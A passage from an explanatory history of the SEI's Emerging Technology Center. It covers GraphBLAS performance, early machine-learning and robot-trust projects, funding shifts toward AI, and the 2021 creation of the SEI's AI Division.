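| Search | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 3.32 |
| Shortest paths | 2.02 | 8.54 | 0.21 | 46.79 |
| PageRank (ranking points by their links) | 15.16 | 17.21 | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| Betweenness (finding points that many shortest paths cross) | 10.82 | 9.25 | 1.50 | 34.40 |
| Connected components (finding separate pieces) | 0.23 | 1.47 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
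| Triangle counting | 79.58 | 239.58 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

On the Twitter graph, GraphBLAS was slightly faster at computing betweenness and took one and a half times as long to run a search, which is reasonable given how much simpler the code is. On the road network, it took more than 200 times as long to find shortest paths. People on Twitter are only a few links apart, so a search takes a few big steps. Crossing the road network takes nearly 7,000 steps, each with very little to compute, and the library has to set aside and release memory at each one.

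Some of the other delays come from dividing the work into standard operations. To count triangles, the GraphBLAS program builds a whole matrix of intermediate results, adds them up and discards the matrix. A hand-written program can add up the results as it computes them. Szárnyas and colleagues pointed out that the specification allows a library to merge such steps automatically, but SuiteSparse did not yet do so.

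GraphBLAS compares far better with slower software. The slides for McMillan's 2023 talk include tests on 12 graphs in which GraphBLAS ran PageRank 50 to 4,200 times faster than NetworkX, a popular Python graph library. It was only 2 to 27 times faster than another NetworkX version of PageRank that uses faster numerical code. Much of the larger speedup is therefore due to the slowness of plain Python.

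The method also depends on sparse data. In *Enabling Massive Deep Neural Networks with the GraphBLAS* (2017), Kepner, Kumar and colleagues used it to run neural networks, which compute mainly by multiplying matrices of learned numbers called weights. GraphBLAS was faster than an ordinary BLAS library when most of the weights were zero, but slower when few were.

### The standard since then

Version 2.0 of the C specification came out in November 2021. In 2023 McMillan and others were still working on a version for C++, the language of the SEI's own library. They had also released the first stable edition of LAGraph, a collection of ready-made algorithms for people who don't want to write their own in matrix form. It had six finished algorithms and more than a dozen experimental ones, and McMillan's slide about them included the words "Help wanted". SuiteSparse had backing from Intel, Nvidia,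 the database company Redis, and MathWorks, which makes MATLAB. The SEI last changed GBTL's public code in June 2023.

More recent work has returned to one of the ETC's original subjects, computer network data. Jananthan and colleagues, with funding from the US Air Force's AI program, describe matrices in which each row is a source address, each column is a destination and each cell counts the packets of data sent between them. The internet's older addressing system alone allows about 4.3 billion addresses, so even a busy network leaves most rows empty. Each processor can record its share of the traffic in its own matrix, and adding the matrices together gives the counts for all the traffic. For many calculations, the processors can work separately and combine only their results, because of the same distributive rule that allowed the shortest-path program to drop the slower route at point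 4.

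## Early work on machine learning and robots, and the move to an AI Division

By 2015 the ETC was also working on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. In its review of that year, the Software Engineering Institute described plans to read biometric signals such as heart rate from video, set benchmarks for large machine learning systems and build robots that explain their actions. ETC staff had also taught the predictive analytics course for a government customer, but the institute did not name the customer or describe the lessons.

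### Reading a pulse from video

Researchers usually measure heart rate with a sensor that people wear, or in a laboratory where people keep completely still. Neither method suits an airport or border checkpoint, where people are moving. Satya Venneti of the ETC tried to measure heart rate with an ordinary webcam.

Each heartbeat sends blood into the face and reddens it slightly. Venneti's program uses landmarks such as the corners of the eyes to keep track of the forehead and cheeks, where the change is strongest, and follows the color of each pixel there from frame to frame. If the skin reddens and fades 18 times in 15 seconds, the heart rate is 72 beats per minute. Graphics processors handle many pixels at once, so the program can give an answer in under 15 seconds. Any method needs about that much video for a reasonable estimate.

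Venneti tested the prototype on videos from Imperial College London, which showed people in natural settings and came with records of their vital signs. According to the Software Engineering Institute's 2017 review, the prototype was accurate to within two beats per minute. It also detected a spoofed face, which an impostor might use to trick a face recognition system.

This is the clearest number from any of the projects on the 2015 list, but it is hard to know how much it proves. The institute did not report how many people were in the videos, whether two beats was the average error or the largest, or whether the program worked equally well with different skin tones and in poor light. An accurate pulse reading would also not be enough for some of the uses the SEI had in mind. Detecting any pulse helps find living soldiers on a battlefield, but a fast pulse at an airport may come from running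 to catch a flight.

Venneti hoped to combine heart rate with eye movement, voice and posture, and went on to study microexpressions, tiny facial movements that can reveal an emotion someone is trying to hide. According to *CMU SEI Collaboration*, a set of slides by the institute's acting chief technology officer (Boleng, 2018), the aim was to build a prototype that could spot and recognize microexpressions better than people could.

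### Benchmarks for machine learning platforms

An agency that wants to train a large model has to choose hardware and software, and published research is of limited help. A paper might report that training took ten hours, but the agency's computers may have less memory or slower connections than the researchers'. Scott McMillan, who also led the graph project, complained that few of the more than 1,000 machine learning papers published each year contained enough information to reproduce their results. Researchers had limited space and used it to discuss accuracy rather than how they had set up their computers.

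In 2017 McMillan's team built the Performance Measurement Workbench. A researcher picks an operating system that already contains measuring tools and submits a job through a website. The job runs on a cluster of 42 computers at Carnegie Mellon's Parallel Data Lab, each with an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. The workbench records how the processors, memory and disks perform, and saves these figures with the settings and commands that produced them. Another researcher can repeat the job exactly, or change one thing, such as the speed of the network, to see its effect.

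The ETC's original plan, in 2015, was to develop benchmarks that would compare competing platforms fairly and help government and industry choose between them. The workbench could supply the measurements, but the institute's 2017 account doesn't compare any platforms. McMillan said the team was still trying "to determine what's important to measure". That was a sensible place to start, since a benchmark that measures the wrong things would mislead buyers, but agencies still didn't have the buying advice they had been expecting.

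Boleng lists $397,000 for the project in fiscal 2017. The figure probably includes only the money that went to researchers on the Carnegie Mellon campus, because the slides are about work with them. In fiscal 2018 the SEI paid for a related project on benchmarks for graph analytics.

### Robots that explain themselves

The military wants robots for dangerous jobs such as search and rescue or detecting explosives, but a robot saves little effort if its operator has to watch it all the time. If a robot searching a damaged building turns away from the room it was heading for, the operator can't tell whether it has found a blocked door or made a mistake. A short explanation on the control screen would let the operator know which had happened.

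Jonathan Chu and Patrick Dwyer worked on algorithms that produce such explanations automatically. They also added information to the control screen, such as where the robot had been and nearby points of interest, and looked for cues that would help people predict its next move. The project titles in Boleng's slides follow the same progression, from "Why did the robot do that?" in fiscal 2016 and 2017 to "What will the robot do next?" in 2017 and 2018.

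To measure trust, Chu and Dwyer used "neglect tolerance", the length of time a person is willing to ignore a robot before checking on it again. They considered using gaze-tracking glasses to record how long an operator looked at the robot. They hypothesized that people would watch a robot less as it became more predictable. The 2017 review gives this hypothesis but no results from testing it.

The measure also has a weakness, because an operator may look away out of boredom, distraction or misplaced confidence rather than because the robot is reliable. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to compare how often people check on a robot with how often it goes wrong.

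Chu's team also worked on ROS-M for the Army's ground vehicle research center. ROS-M is a military version of the Robot Operating System, a free collection of software for building robots. It adds simulation and security checks, and lets developers share components that they can't release publicly for national security reasons. Chu was designing a registry where developers could search in ordinary language for components that worked with their hardware and met their security requirements. He planned to pass improvements back to the public version where possible.

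### Network defense and 3D printing

Andrew Mellinger's team began its project on networks that keep changing to confuse attackers in October 2015, and had a more detailed design by 2017. One part of the system reasons about the whole network and proposes changes, which a person can approve before they take effect. The rest is a loose group of programs spread across the network. The combination makes sense because a central planner can coordinate defenses that might otherwise conflict, but would be an obvious target if everything depended on it.

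Boleng lists the project under a code for the Department of Homeland Security's science and technology office, so that office was probably the customer. Boleng also reports that the team developed a platform in fiscal 2016. In the following year's review, Mellinger still described better security as a future benefit of the platform. The review includes no test of whether the platform kept attackers out. By 2018 Mellinger was leading the SEI's software work on a wireless network for battlefields, in which every device would also relay messages for the others.

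The 3D printing project ran through fiscal 2016 and 2017 with help from Carnegie Mellon faculty. Boleng gives its title and dates but no results, and the 2017 review has no article about it.

Some of these projects may have produced reports that the public can't read, so missing results don't necessarily mean that a project failed. By default, only the Defense Department and its contractors may see the SEI's work. To publish it for everyone, the institute needs the department to designate it as fundamental research. Boleng called the approval process "onerous", though improving.

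### How AI came to fill more of the portfolio

In an introduction to the Software Engineering Institute's 2017 review, SEI director Paul Nielsen mentioned artificial intelligence once, after software quality, cost and security. In the *2018 SEI Year in Review*, he wrote that the institute's machine learning and AI work had been growing quickly for several years. In February 2018, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had encouraged this work by recommending that the SEI, among others, set up research programs on practical uses of machine learning in defense.

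The institute's line funding had already begun to shift. Boleng divides it into seven technical areas, and these are the three closest to the ETC's work on data, robots and people's use of machines, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Data modeling and analysis | Autonomy | Human-machine interaction | Total | Share of line funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.59 | 13% |
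| 2015 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.70 | 15% |
| 2016 | 2.55 | 1.60 | 2.65 | 6.80 | 30% |
| 2017 | 3.80 | 4.15 | 3.20 | 11.15 | 57% |
| 2018 | 4.09 | 2.20 | 1.35 | 7.64 | 40% |

The share more than quadrupled in three years before falling in 2018. (Another slide has lower amounts for 2018, which work out to 34 percent.) The figures cover the whole institute and are only a rough guide to spending on AI. For example, the data category includes the graph library and a study of software costs, while a project that used machine learning to test the reliability of jet engines is in a different category.

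About a quarter of line funding went to one-year exploratory projects costing $350,000 to $500,000 each. These were meant to find out whether an emerging technology had a military use, and successful ones could grow into larger projects. They suited the center, which looked for "recently possible" technologies, because it could try an idea without committing the institute to years of work.

In 2018 the ETC's Ritwik Gupta and two interns, Alex Fulton and Kaylene Stocking, entered xView, a Pentagon competition to locate and identify objects in satellite images. The images were so large that the team cut them into squares, or "chips", for the program to process. A simple grid can cut a truck in half, so that neither square shows enough of it to recognize. Gupta's team made the squares overlap so that a truck cut off in one might appear whole in another, and adjusted the overlap to how densely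 objects filled each square. The program then combined its results from neighboring squares.

The entry finished in the top five. Unlike most of the evidence on the ETC's projects, this ranking came from outsiders, but the SEI's account doesn't give the team's score or the number of entrants.

Oren Wright led a project on recognizing emotions from voices, with Daniel Justice and Will Boler of the SEI and Rita Singh of Carnegie Mellon. Singh's technique looks for tiny variations in pitch and loudness within individual speech sounds, which an analysis of whole phrases can miss. The team planned to rate each voice on continuous scales of pleasure, arousal and dominance instead of sorting voices into categories such as "angry" or "afraid". Anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated, for example, but an angry person usually feels more in control. In 2018 the team was still building its database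 of voices and designing the software, so it had no accuracy figures to report.

### AI engineering and the new division

Gaston told the SEI's 2018 reviewers that the institute was concentrating on "narrow AI", programs that do a single task better than a person can. He argued that the government needed a mature discipline of AI engineering to use these programs on military problems, and that the SEI could help develop one because it had already done so for software engineering.

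The argument is based on the difference between a model that works in a demonstration and a system people can depend on. A model that finds vehicles in summer satellite images may do badly when it snows. An enemy may paint vehicles to fool it or tamper with its training data. Someone has to monitor its accuracy, retrain it when accuracy falls, and check that the new version is safe to use. In 2018 the SEI was working on several of these problems, including how to prepare data, verify AI systems, and detect changes in the data or interference by an adversary.

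Carnegie Mellon University later credited the ETC with starting AI engineering at the SEI, but other parts of the institute also helped develop it. Bobbie Stempfley, who ran the CERT Division, chaired the institute's AI strategy team, which included Gaston. Other SEI groups were using machine learning to search drone video and find security flaws in code.

Carnegie Mellon announced the AI Division in mid-2021, with Gaston as director. The division would study applied AI and the engineering problems of designing and building AI systems. By then the university defined AI engineering as a combination of systems engineering, software engineering, computer science and human-centered design, and the SEI was leading a national initiative to develop it as a profession.

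Nielsen compared the new division with the SEI, which the Defense Department had created to bring engineering discipline to software. He wanted AI to make the same move from "one-time, custom-crafted solutions" to systems that organizations could reproduce, expand and rely on. Gaston wanted to do AI engineering on a larger scale, start new projects and work more closely with Carnegie Mellon's AI researchers. He described the work of the ETC and other parts of the SEI as the foundation for this.

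The comparison with software engineering is partly reasonable, since the military was buying both technologies faster than it was learning to build them reliably. But engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, whereas a machine learning model's behavior also depends on its training data, and the model may fail on inputs that nobody thought to test. Dionisio de Niz of the SEI made a similar point in 2017: "This software learns, but you don't know exactly what it will learn." Software engineering methods would therefore need additions to work for machine learning.

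Gaston and the ETC's work on AI engineering moved to the division, but the announcement did not mention closing the ETC or merging it into the division. A merger seems likely because the ETC's research by then centered on advanced computing, applied AI and machine learning, and human-machine interaction, which would fit into an AI division. A later biography, *Dr. Matt Gaston*, from INSA, an association of intelligence and national security professionals, lists the AI Division as his only current post at the SEI. It is less clear what happened to work outside AI, such as the cyber intelligence studies.

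Gaston was still running the division in September 2025, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Delivering Next-Generation AI Capabilities* (2025), a podcast in which he discussed its work for the military. Carnegie Mellon University told its staff that a new five-year contract for the SEI, with a ceiling of $1.5 billion, had taken effect that July. This allows an average of $300 million a year, compared with $173 million a year over the ten years of the previous contract. The institute had also returned to the question of trust, which Chu and Dwyer had studied with robots. In 2023 it and the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* describes as a multiyear effort to develop standards and tests for military AI. "Calibrated"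 means that people should trust a system only as far as its abilities justify. In November 2026 the university named Jason Brown to succeed Nielsen as the SEI's director.
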